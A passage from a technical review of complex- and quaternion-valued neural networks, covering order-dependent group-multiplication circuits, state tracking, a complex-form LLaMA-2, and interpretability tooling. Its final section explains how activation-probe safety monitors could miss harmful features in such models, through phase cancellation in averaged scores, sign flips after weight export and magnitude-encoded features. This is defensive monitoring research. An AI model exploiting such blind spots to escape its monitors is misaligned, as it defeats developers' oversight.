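Two-sided layers need different test values, because k and −k produce the same rotation there. In such a layer, i and j are half turns about perpendicular axes, and those half turns commute. Quarter turns about the same axes don't commute, so a researcher who tried only those half turns would wrongly conclude that order didn't matter.

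The real part of p·q·p⁻¹·q⁻¹ is a useful summary of how much the order matters for two multipliers p and q of length one. It is 1 if they commute, −1 for i and j, and 0.5 for the two quarter turns. It doesn't change if we rotate the unit and undo the rotation elsewhere, so it describes the model rather than an arbitrary choice of weights.

### Which decompositions survive

A network that always multiplies by its weights on the left keeps much of the structure that circuit analysis needs. As with a quaternion SAE, we can write a feature's coefficient on the right and follow the feature's direction through the whole path without changing the coefficient. We can also split the output into a sum over paths, because quaternion multiplication distributes over addition.

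Singular values are well defined too. A quaternion matrix has a decomposition W = U·S·V† in which the singular values in S are real, so they commute with everything. If one singular value differs from the others, its directions u and v are fixed up to a shared quaternion p of length one, which cancels:

(u·p)·(v·p)† = u·p·conj(p)·v† = u·v†

When a quaternion matrix is rewritten as a real matrix, each singular value appears four times, compared with twice for a complex matrix. For example, the weight 1 + i + j + k stretches every quaternion by a factor of 2, so its four-by-four real matrix has the singular value 2 four times. A researcher who removes directions to find a circuit should therefore keep or remove each group of four directions together.

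Eigenvalues need more care. They describe how a map changes the directions that it only scales or rotates, which matters most in a recurrent network that applies the same map many times. A left eigenvalue satisfies W·x = λ·x, and a right eigenvalue satisfies W·x = x·λ. For the single weight W = i, the only left eigenvalue is i. But

i·(1 + k) = i − j = (1 + k)·(−j)

so −j is a right eigenvalue. In fact, every imaginary quaternion of length one is a right eigenvalue of this weight.

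The right eigenvalues are still the better ones to report, because rotating the state and undoing the rotation elsewhere leaves the set of right eigenvalues unchanged, while it turns the left eigenvalue i into p·i·conj(p), which could be j or k. The quaternions in such a set differ only in the axis of their imaginary part, which is arbitrary. They have the same real part and the same length of imaginary part, which together determine how much the state shrinks and how far it turns at each step.

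We can't tell the order of two steps from the right eigenvalues of their product. For example, i·j = k and j·i = −k have the same right eigenvalues, as do p·q and q·p for any nonzero quaternions p and q. Reordering three steps can change the eigenvalues, since i·j·k = −1 but i·k·j = 1. To study order in a pair of steps, we have to track a particular state through them.

### Real networks that learn to multiply permutations

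The closest experimental evidence comes from real-valued networks trained to multiply elements of a group, a set of operations that we can combine and undo. The main example is S₅, the group of 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives a different arrangement from doing the swaps in the opposite order.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that these networks use representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element, so that multiplying matrices matches combining elements. In their account, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them in its hidden layer, and scores each candidate answer c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of

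ρ(a)·ρ(b)·ρ(c)⁻¹

The trace is highest when c = ab. The circular method for modular addition is a special case in which the matrices are rotations of a plane and therefore commute.

In one S₅ network, two representations explained 84.8 per cent of the variation in the output scores. They were the sign representation, a single number that shows whether a permutation takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation, which uses four-by-four matrices. Removing the hidden-layer directions for the product in the standard representation raised the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.55, a higher loss than giving all 120 answers equal probability.

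Chughtai and colleagues found the same general pattern in seven groups, five of them non-commutative, but the choice of representations varied between training runs, so explaining one trained network was not enough to know which circuits another would contain. Across 50 runs on S₅, networks learned the sign and standard representations most often. They learned the standard representation more often than another of the same dimension, sometimes learned a five-dimensional one, and never learned the largest, which has six dimensions.

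Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same task and architecture in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) and reached a different conclusion. They found that neurons respond to cosets, which are sets formed by multiplying every element of a smaller group by one fixed element, such as the set of all permutations that send object 1 to position 5. A neuron for this set receives one number from each of the two input permutations, and the numbers add up to zero if and only if the product belongs to the set. An active neuron therefore rules out the set, and enough neurons together leave only one possible answer.

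They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the one-by-one matrices of the sign representation. They also replaced ReLU with the absolute value, which, on their account, should make the neurons better detectors. The loss fell, and accuracy stayed at 100 per cent.

One of their interventions comes close to testing order. Swapping the embeddings of the left and right inputs cut average accuracy from 99.99 to 1 per cent. A network that cleanly computed ba instead of ab would have scored 5.8 per cent, because that share of pairs in S₅ commutes. The actual accuracy was near the chance level of 0.8 per cent, which suggests that the swap scrambled the inputs rather than just reversing the multiplication. The network encodes left and right inputs differently, but this result doesn't show how it combines them in order.

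### How far later work settles the dispute

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found that both descriptions fit the neurons but neither fully explains how the neurons work together. In their account, the network learns a small set of points that the representation's matrices move onto one another. For the standard representation of S₅, these are five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. A circuit has neurons for every ordered pair of points, so this one needs at least 25 neurons.

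This explains why networks tend to learn the standard representation rather than the other four-dimensional one, whose smallest set has ten points and would need 100 neurons. For A₅, the group of 60 even permutations of five objects, the points that Wu and colleagues extracted from one network's weights form an icosahedron in three-dimensional space. The icosahedron's rotations form a group with the same structure as A₅. Quaternions could describe these rotations, but the network contains only real numbers.

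Wu and colleagues tested their account by writing a program that uses it to prove a minimum accuracy for a trained network without trying every input. The program guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 of 100 S₅ networks and ran about three times as fast as checking every input. A similar program based on cosets alone could not guarantee any accuracy for any network. This failure is weaker evidence than the first program's success, because the coset program's assumptions might have been needlessly pessimistic. Wu and colleagues also repeated the earlier interventions on a network that the coset account could not explain. The results went in the same direction, so the interventions support the coset account less than they had seemed to.

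More recent theory supports the role of representations. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, studied two-layer networks that square their hidden activations and train on the complete multiplication table. They proved that each neuron almost surely settles on a single representation (and its complex conjugate, if different), where its weights reduce to a rank-one matrix. This matches the form that Wu and colleagues found in trained networks, but the proof doesn't show that neurons must also respond to cosets.

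In the newest experiment, reported in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) trained S₅ networks restricted to chosen subspaces. The table gives the median of the networks' best test accuracies.

| Space available to the network | Dimensions | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 120 | 100.0 |
| One complete four-dimensional representation | 16 | 100.0 |
| Half of that representation's space | 8 | 23.4 |
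| Random subspace | 16 | 0.8 |
| Coset basis | 5 | 1.7 |
| Completed coset basis | 17 | 100.0 |

The coset basis that failed has five dimensions, which can describe the cosets of only one smaller group, so its failure is not strong evidence against Stander and colleagues. Their account uses 25 sets of the form "object a goes to position b", which together span 17 dimensions. The completed basis, which worked perfectly, also has 17 dimensions. The two accounts seem to describe nearly the same space in different ways.

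Jeong and colleagues also trained 20 unrestricted networks, all of which favoured the representation associated with the coset circuit. The typical network had 90.5 per cent of its embedding in that representation's space, compared with 13.3 per cent at random. This helps to settle which space the networks use, but not which calculation they carry out there. Wu and colleagues give the most complete account of that calculation, but it leaves about half of their S₅ networks unexplained.

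The experiment is also relevant to one-sided quaternion networks. Group multiplication stays consistent if we relabel both inputs, because (g·a)·(b·h) = g·(a·b)·h. Jeong and colleagues proved that a subspace can respect the relabelling on one side and still contain only part of a representation. A researcher who checks symmetry on only one side could therefore find a subspace that is too small.

### Long products and diagonal memories

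These networks multiply only two elements. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) extends the task to longer sequences and proves that two-layer networks need a width that grows exponentially with sequence length. A recurrent network can instead keep a running product and multiply it by one new element at a time. The order of multiplication matters most in this kind of task, which is called state tracking.

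Complex rotations in a fixed set of planes can't form such a running product. If each input multiplies a complex state by its own number, then

λ₃·λ₂·λ₁·h = λ₁·λ₃·λ₂·h

and the final state is the same for every ordering of the inputs. Adding more coordinates doesn't help if each still has its own separate multiplier, because diagonal matrices commute. This includes Mamba-3, whose rotations solve parity.

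State-space models also add a new term at each step, which makes the state depend on order. For example, doubling a number and then adding 1 gives a different result from adding 1 and then doubling. But *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (Shakerinava, Khavari and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single complex diagonal layer still can't track a non-commutative group at finite precision.

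Their argument uses rotations about different centres. Suppose one input turns the state a quarter turn about 0, and another turns it a quarter turn back about 1. Together they give

−i·(i·h − 1) + 1 = h + 1 + i

The rotations cancel, but the state has moved by 1 + i. After 100 repetitions it has moved by 100 + 100i, and it eventually leaves the range that the computer can represent. Coordinates that shrink, grow or drift can't store a group element reliably, so the layer can use only rotations about shared centres, which commute.

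Several layers can do more. To track permutations of three objects, for example, one layer can record whether the permutation is even or odd, and the next can use that to choose the direction of a threefold rotation. Shakerinava and colleagues showed that k layers are enough exactly when the group can be built up in k commutative stages. In their experiments, though, networks with enough layers often failed to learn the task.

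No number of diagonal layers is enough for A₅ or S₅. Shakerinava and colleagues prove this without relying on the unproved conjecture about computational complexity that earlier arguments need, including the one in *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025). *Yggdrasil* (2026) also derives a limit on depth for stacks in which each layer's multiplier can depend on the states of the layers below.

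### How quaternion rotations could record order

In principle, one quaternion could do what no stack of diagonal complex layers can. Let each input multiply the state from the left:

h_t = q(x_t)·h_(t−1)

To track products in A₅, we assign each of its 60 elements a quaternion for the matching rotation of an icosahedron. Since q and −q describe the same rotation, the state can take 120 values, and the output layer treats opposite values as the same element. The running product reflects the order of the inputs, at least until rounding errors build up. This construction shows that a solution exists, but training might not find it.

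Real-valued recurrent networks can get similar behaviour from reflections, because two reflections make a rotation and rotations about different axes generally don't commute. *M²RNN* (2026) cites earlier work in which transitions built from k − 1 reflections can track permutations of k objects. That many reflections are enough because any permutation of k objects takes at most k − 1 swaps, and each swap is a reflection.

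Models in which the order of multiplication matters are harder to describe with phases. Rochau (2026) explains in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* that one fixed set of coordinates can make every transition diagonal only if all the transitions commute and each can be made diagonal on its own. The Mamba models meet this condition, so we can describe each input by a list of angles and shrinking factors. DeltaNet and DeltaProduct, which use reflection-like transitions, generally don't meet it. We can still calculate angles for each of their transitions separately, but these angles refer to different planes and don't add up along a sequence.

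Rochau also shows that, if every transition is reversible, we can choose new coordinates at each step so that the state doesn't appear to change between inputs. The outputs stay the same, but the rules for writing to and reading from the state may then depend on every earlier input. Someone who examined only the transitions would miss the part of the network that records order.

It is unclear whether anyone has traced an order-dependent circuit in a quaternion network, or in a recurrent network with non-commuting transitions. Small models trained on permutations are the best candidates for a first attempt. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates in Mamba-3* (2026) uses a suitable task, in which each input swaps two neighbouring objects out of five and the model must report the running product of the swaps. It also uses addition modulo five as a commutative comparison.

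In this task, swapping objects 1 and 2 commutes with swapping objects 3 and 4, but not with swapping objects 2 and 3, so the commuting pair can serve as a control for an ordered-pair test. We could exchange two adjacent inputs in the middle of a sequence and compare the states that follow. If the inputs commute, the two states should give the same answers for every continuation; otherwise, the answers should differ. We could then copy the state from one version of the sequence into the other. If that state carries the running product, all later answers should switch to those for the sequence it came from. Multiplying the two measured transitions in each order should also predict both states, which would connect the model's behaviour to a specific calculation.

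## What interpretability would need if these networks were scaled up

No leading language model is known to use complex or quaternion activations, and the largest fully complex language model has 1.3 billion weights. If a developer trained a frontier model with such activations, its safety team would have to adapt its software and retest any monitor that reads activations. The team could practise much of this work today on a 7-billion-parameter model that exists in both real and complex form.

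### A real language model in complex form

*Fairy2i* (Wang, Tan and colleagues, 2025) converts LLaMA-2 7B, a real-valued language model from Meta, to complex form without changing its outputs. It pairs up the model's coordinates into complex numbers z and writes every matrix in the attention and feed-forward layers as a widely linear map, Wz + V·conj(z).

They then compressed the weights. As in iFairy, they rounded each complex weight to 1, −1, i or −i and multiplied the result by a scale. Each matrix has one scale for real values and one for imaginary values. For example, if the real scale is 0.5, the weight 0.6 − 0.2i becomes 0.5. A second stage rounds the remaining error, 0.1 − 0.2i, in the same way. If its imaginary scale is 0.15, the error becomes −0.15i, and the final weight is 0.5 − 0.15i.

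Rounding this coarse usually damages a trained model badly, so Wang, Tan and colleagues trained theirs on another 30 billion tokens. The model computed its outputs with the rounded weights, while training updated a full-precision copy. Every four real weights become two complex weights of two bits each, so one stage of rounding uses one bit per original weight and two stages use two.

| Version of LLaMA-2 7B | Bits per weight | Perplexity on web text | Average accuracy on five tests (%) |
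|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 6.63 | 64.72 |
| Real, weights of −1 and 1 | 1 | 11.75 | 46.21 |
| Complex, one stage | 1 | 11.03 | 48.66 |
| Real, weights of −1, 0 and 1 | 1.58 | 11.06 | 48.70 |
| AQLM, a real-valued method without the long retraining | 2 | 8.54 | 57.28 |
| Complex, two stages | 2 | 7.85 | 62.00 |

At one bit, the complex version beat the real one, but the reason may have been zeros in its equivalent real matrix rather than phase. A real one-bit layer can't contain zeros. Suppose all the scales in the complex version equal s. If the rounded weights in W and V are both s, the matching block of the real matrix is [2s, 0; 0, 0]. If they are s and i·s, the block is [s, s; s, s]. Of the 16 possible blocks, eight have a single nonzero entry and eight have four. The real version that allows zeros did about as well as the one-stage complex version, though it uses more bits.

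The two-stage result is the most impressive, but the comparison lacks a real-valued model trained with the same two-stage rounding. The result also depends heavily on the learning rate. In a run with a different learning rate, the two-stage model reached a worse perplexity of 8.74, and the gap between those two runs is larger than the gap between the real-valued and complex-valued one-bit models.

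### Running the same tools on both forms

The exact rewriting makes it possible to test interpretability tools, though no one seems to have published such a test. Before compression, both forms compute the same function from the same numbers, so a linear probe with the usual penalty should reach the same accuracy on both, and gradient times input should give the same total for each pair of coordinates. Any difference beyond rounding error means the tool has a bug. For example, code that fails to conjugate the gradient gives −1 instead of 7 for an activation of 3 − 4i and a gradient of 1 − i.

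Complex sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have no exact real counterpart, so the uncompressed model can serve as a negative control. Nobody trained it to use phase, so any clear phase structure a complex SAE finds in it is probably a false positive. Pairing the coordinates at random gives many other complex-valued forms of the same model, which would show how much the results vary with the pairing alone. Queries and keys are an exception, because LLaMA-2 already rotates fixed pairs of their coordinates to encode position.

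After compression, the pairing of real and imaginary coordinates used in training is special because the rounding acts on those pairs. We could train two-dimensional blocks on the activations, without constraining them to follow this pairing, and measure how often the plane each block spans is closed under multiplication by i. If the planes are closed more often when i is defined by the training pairing than when it is defined by random pairings, complex training has probably changed how the model represents features.

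The extra training and coarse rounding would change the model even without complex numbers, so the experiment also needs a real-valued control. The version with weights of −1, 0 and 1 is a good choice because it had the same training settings as the one-stage complex model and almost matches its perplexity and accuracy. A difference between the two is unlikely to come from one being a better language model.

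An easier first step is to check whether V's share of the squared weights in each layer moves towards zero or one during training. The share probably starts near a half.

A negative result would be weak evidence about other complex networks, though. LLaMA-2's feed-forward layers apply their nonlinearity to each coordinate separately, like a split activation, so training is unlikely to give phase a meaning. A model trained from scratch with modReLU could give a very different result.

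### The rotating-frame problem

In recurrent networks, the numbers in memory may not be the state that the equations describe. Mallick and Choi (2026), in *When Labels Are Scarce*, give a clear example. Their small network diagnoses machine faults from vibrations, and each entry in its memory follows

q_t = α_t·e^(−iθ)·q_(t−1) + (1 − α_t)·b_t·u_t

Here u_t is the new input, b_t controls how the network writes it to memory, and α_t controls how much of the old state remains. The angle θ is fixed after training. The network reads the memory by computing Re(conj(c_t)·q_t), where c_t is the read vector.

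The fast software they used only handles real multipliers, so they stored a rotated state instead:

r_t = e^(itθ)·q_t

To find how r_t changes, we multiply the update for q_t by e^(itθ). In the first term, e^(itθ)·e^(−iθ) = e^(i(t−1)θ), which turns q_(t−1) into r_(t−1). The result is

r_t = α_t·r_(t−1) + (1 − α_t)·e^(itθ)·b_t·u_t

The old state now only shrinks, and the rotation has moved into the write vector. Rotating the read vector by the same angle keeps the output unchanged:

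Re(conj(e^(itθ)·c_t)·r_t) = Re(conj(c_t)·q_t)

A tool that reads r_t will find the same content at different phases. Suppose θ = 30° and the network writes the same phase-zero input at steps 3 and 6. The first write enters the stored state at 90° and the second at 180°. A linear probe trained on many positions would be unable to correct for this rotation because it varies from one activation to the next.

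The solution is to compute q_t = e^(−itθ)·r_t before using the tool. In the example, this rotates the first write back by 90° and the second by 180°, so both have phase zero. q_t and r_t have the same magnitude.

In q_t, an item keeps rotating after the network writes it, so its phase depends on its age. Undoing the rotation, as in r_t, keeps the item's phase constant over time, but the phase still depends on the step at which the network wrote it. We should therefore use q_t to study what the network has just written, but r_t may be more convenient for following one item through time.

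Researchers should also check whether the model needs the rotation. In single training runs by Mallick and Choi, removing it lowered the score on their main gearbox test from 48.6 to 39.8 per cent but slightly raised the score on one set of bearing recordings.

### Rotations that depend on the text

Mamba-3 has the same problem at a larger scale, and knowing the step number isn't enough to solve it because each token determines its own rotation. In the equations from Lahoti and colleagues, the stored state is the true state rotated backwards by Θ_t, the sum of all the angles so far. To recover the true state, we rotate each pair of stored coordinates forwards by its own Θ_t.

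The accumulated rotation matters for patching. Suppose one pair turns by 10°, 50° and 20° in text A, a total of 80°, and by 30°, 30° and 90° in text B, a total of 150°. If we copy the stored state from A into B, the model reads it with B's total, so the content is off by 70°. We can fix this by rotating the state by −70° before inserting it, or by copying A's accumulated angle as well.

The accumulated angle should be available, because the model needs it to continue generating text. In an independent implementation, swfsql's *Mamba-3 Inference Caches* lists it among the values saved between tokens. The cache also contains the previous token's key and value, which Mamba-3 uses in its next update. A complete patch has to copy these too, or that update will still use information from the original text.

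For a quaternion recurrence, adding up angles no longer works. Rochau's general rule covers this case. If the stored state is Q_t⁻¹·h_t, multiplying it by Q_t recovers the true state h_t. If the network multiplies its state from the left, Q_t is the product of all the multipliers so far, in order. The software would have to save this running product for every unit.

### What current software supports

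PyTorch, a standard library for building neural networks, can already train complex-valued models. Its gradients point in the direction of steepest increase, so ordinary optimisers work. But PyTorch's *Complex Numbers* (2025) calls complex tensors (arrays of complex numbers) a beta feature. Leading models depend on distributed computing and quantisation (storing numbers in fewer bits), and the document lists both among the areas without full support.

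Speed has been another obstacle. PyTorch has a compiler that makes models run faster, but it couldn't compile a whole model that used complex tensors, as Abbasi (2026) explains in *Accelerating Complex-Valued Tensors with torch.compile*. In September, PyTorch (2026) announced experimental support in version 2.14. The compiler stores the real and imaginary parts as two separate tensors, which lets it use fast code written for real matrices.

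PyTorch's *Complex Number Support in torch.compile* (2026) warns of remaining problems with viewing a complex tensor as a real one and with modifying a complex input in place. Interpretability tools often need both, the first to rewrite complex values as real ones and the second to switch off part of an activation. Many functions that use these operations may still compile, but researchers may have to run the model uncompiled, which is slower.

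PyTorch also lacked a complex type built from bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models. Abbasi's team has written one. Without it, a developer would probably store the real and imaginary parts in two ordinary bfloat16 tensors. Existing tools would run on these without changes, but they wouldn't track which real and imaginary coordinates belong together.

The libraries for reading and changing activations are closer to ready. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes "hooks", named points in a model where a researcher can save or replace an activation. They pass the tensor through unchanged and rely on PyTorch's own machinery, so they should accept complex numbers, although the documentation doesn't mention them. nnsight is advertised as working with any PyTorch model. Analysis functions built on these libraries, such as the TransformerLens function that reapplies a model's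 normalisation to saved activations, may need complex versions.

Recurrent states are harder to reach. TransformerLens' page on ssm2_mixer, its wrapper module for Mamba-2, lists hooks on the layer's input, output and some intermediate values, but none on the recurrent state. The wrapper can instead calculate how much each earlier token contributes to each later one, which the page recommends for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. A Mamba-3 version would have to include the rotation between the two tokens. That rotation depends only on Θ_t − Θ_s, where s is the earlier position, so this method would avoid the rotating-frame problem.

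### Costs for a layer of 4,096 complex units

A layer of 4,096 complex units produces 8,192 real numbers per token. Saving them for a million tokens takes about 33 gigabytes in PyTorch's standard complex type, or half that in a 16-bit format. The table counts each tool's learned parameters, excluding offsets and thresholds. The SAE figures include the encoder and decoder, and assume 65,536 dictionary entries.

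| Tool | Real numbers to learn |
|---|---|
| Linear probe with one real output | 8,192 |
| Complex probe for a circular property | 8,192 |
| Two separate real probes for the same property | 16,384 |
| Quadratic probe on all conjugate products | 16.8 million |
| Ordinary real SAE | 1.07 billion |
| Complex SAE | 1.07 billion |
| SAE with free blocks of two | 2.15 billion |

Linear probes stay cheap. A full quadratic probe has about 2,000 times as many weights, so it would easily overfit a few thousand labelled examples. A smaller version could learn a handful of complex directions w and use the squared magnitudes

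|Σ conj(w_j)·z_j|²

as its inputs. These don't change when the whole activation rotates. With eight directions, the probe would have about 65,500 weights.

The complex and ordinary SAEs have the same number of parameters, but they suit different kinds of features. If every feature were a circle and an ordinary SAE used eight dictionary entries for each, it would need 8.6 billion parameters to represent 65,536 features, and its reconstructions would still be rough. The complex SAE's phases would be wasted if most features were on-or-off properties.

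The complex SAE uses less memory than free blocks, but its encoder normally does as many real multiplications. Wang, Tan and colleagues used a trick from Gauss that computes each complex product with three real multiplications instead of four, in exchange for extra additions, and the same trick would work here.

A layer of 4,096 quaternion units would produce 16,384 real numbers per token. A quaternion sparse autoencoder of the same size would have 2.15 billion parameters, and one with free blocks of four would have 8.6 billion.

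### Monitors trained on real activations

Probes began as a research tool, but developers now also build them as safety monitors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) cites studies in which probes detected high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent, often earlier and with less computation than classifiers that read text. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) presents an open-source library that runs probes while a model serves users and can stop a response before the next token. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) describes a probe that scores every token for harmful hacking assistance, but reports that practical problems still prevent wide adoption of probes.

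Developers would first need to retest the assumption that a property such as harmful intent has a fixed direction. This may hold in a complex model with split activations. In a model with phase-preserving activations, the property might instead appear in magnitudes or relative phases, and a linear monitor could miss it. A developer could check by training a linear probe and a small magnitude-based probe on the same labelled conversations. If the magnitude-based probe performs much better, the linear monitor isn't enough.

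Averaging scores over tokens could also fail. Some monitors use a moving average of recent scores to reduce false alarms. Suppose a harmful feature has magnitude 1 on three tokens in a row, with phases of 0°, 120° and 240°. A linear probe aligned with 0° gives scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which average to zero. The squared magnitude is 1 on every token, so averaging it would preserve the signal. Monitors that use attention to weight tokens might partly avoid the problem, but this would also need testing.

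If an ordinary SAE splits a complex feature into several entries, a monitor that tracks only one of them will miss the feature at other phases.

Updating the model could also break a monitor. Because of phase freedom, a developer could export weights that give identical outputs but have different internal phases. If one unit's phase shifts by 180°, its contribution to a linear probe's score changes sign. Tests of the model's answers would not detect this, so the developer should rerun the monitor on saved examples after every export.

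Khatri's library lets a developer specify which tensors to capture, from which layers and at which token positions. For a complex model, the specification should also record how each tensor stores its real and imaginary parts and, for a recurrent state, where to find the accumulated rotation. The library has fallbacks for probes that take too long, but they would not catch a probe that reads the wrong phases, because it would run on time and return plausible scores.

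The two forms of LLaMA-2 would allow a direct test. A team could train a harm monitor on the original model and confirm that it gives the same scores on the uncompressed complex form. They could then run it on the one-stage complex model and on the real model with weights of −1, 0 and 1. Both compressed models will probably need a retrained monitor. If retraining restores accuracy on the real model but not on the complex one, the linear design is probably the problem.
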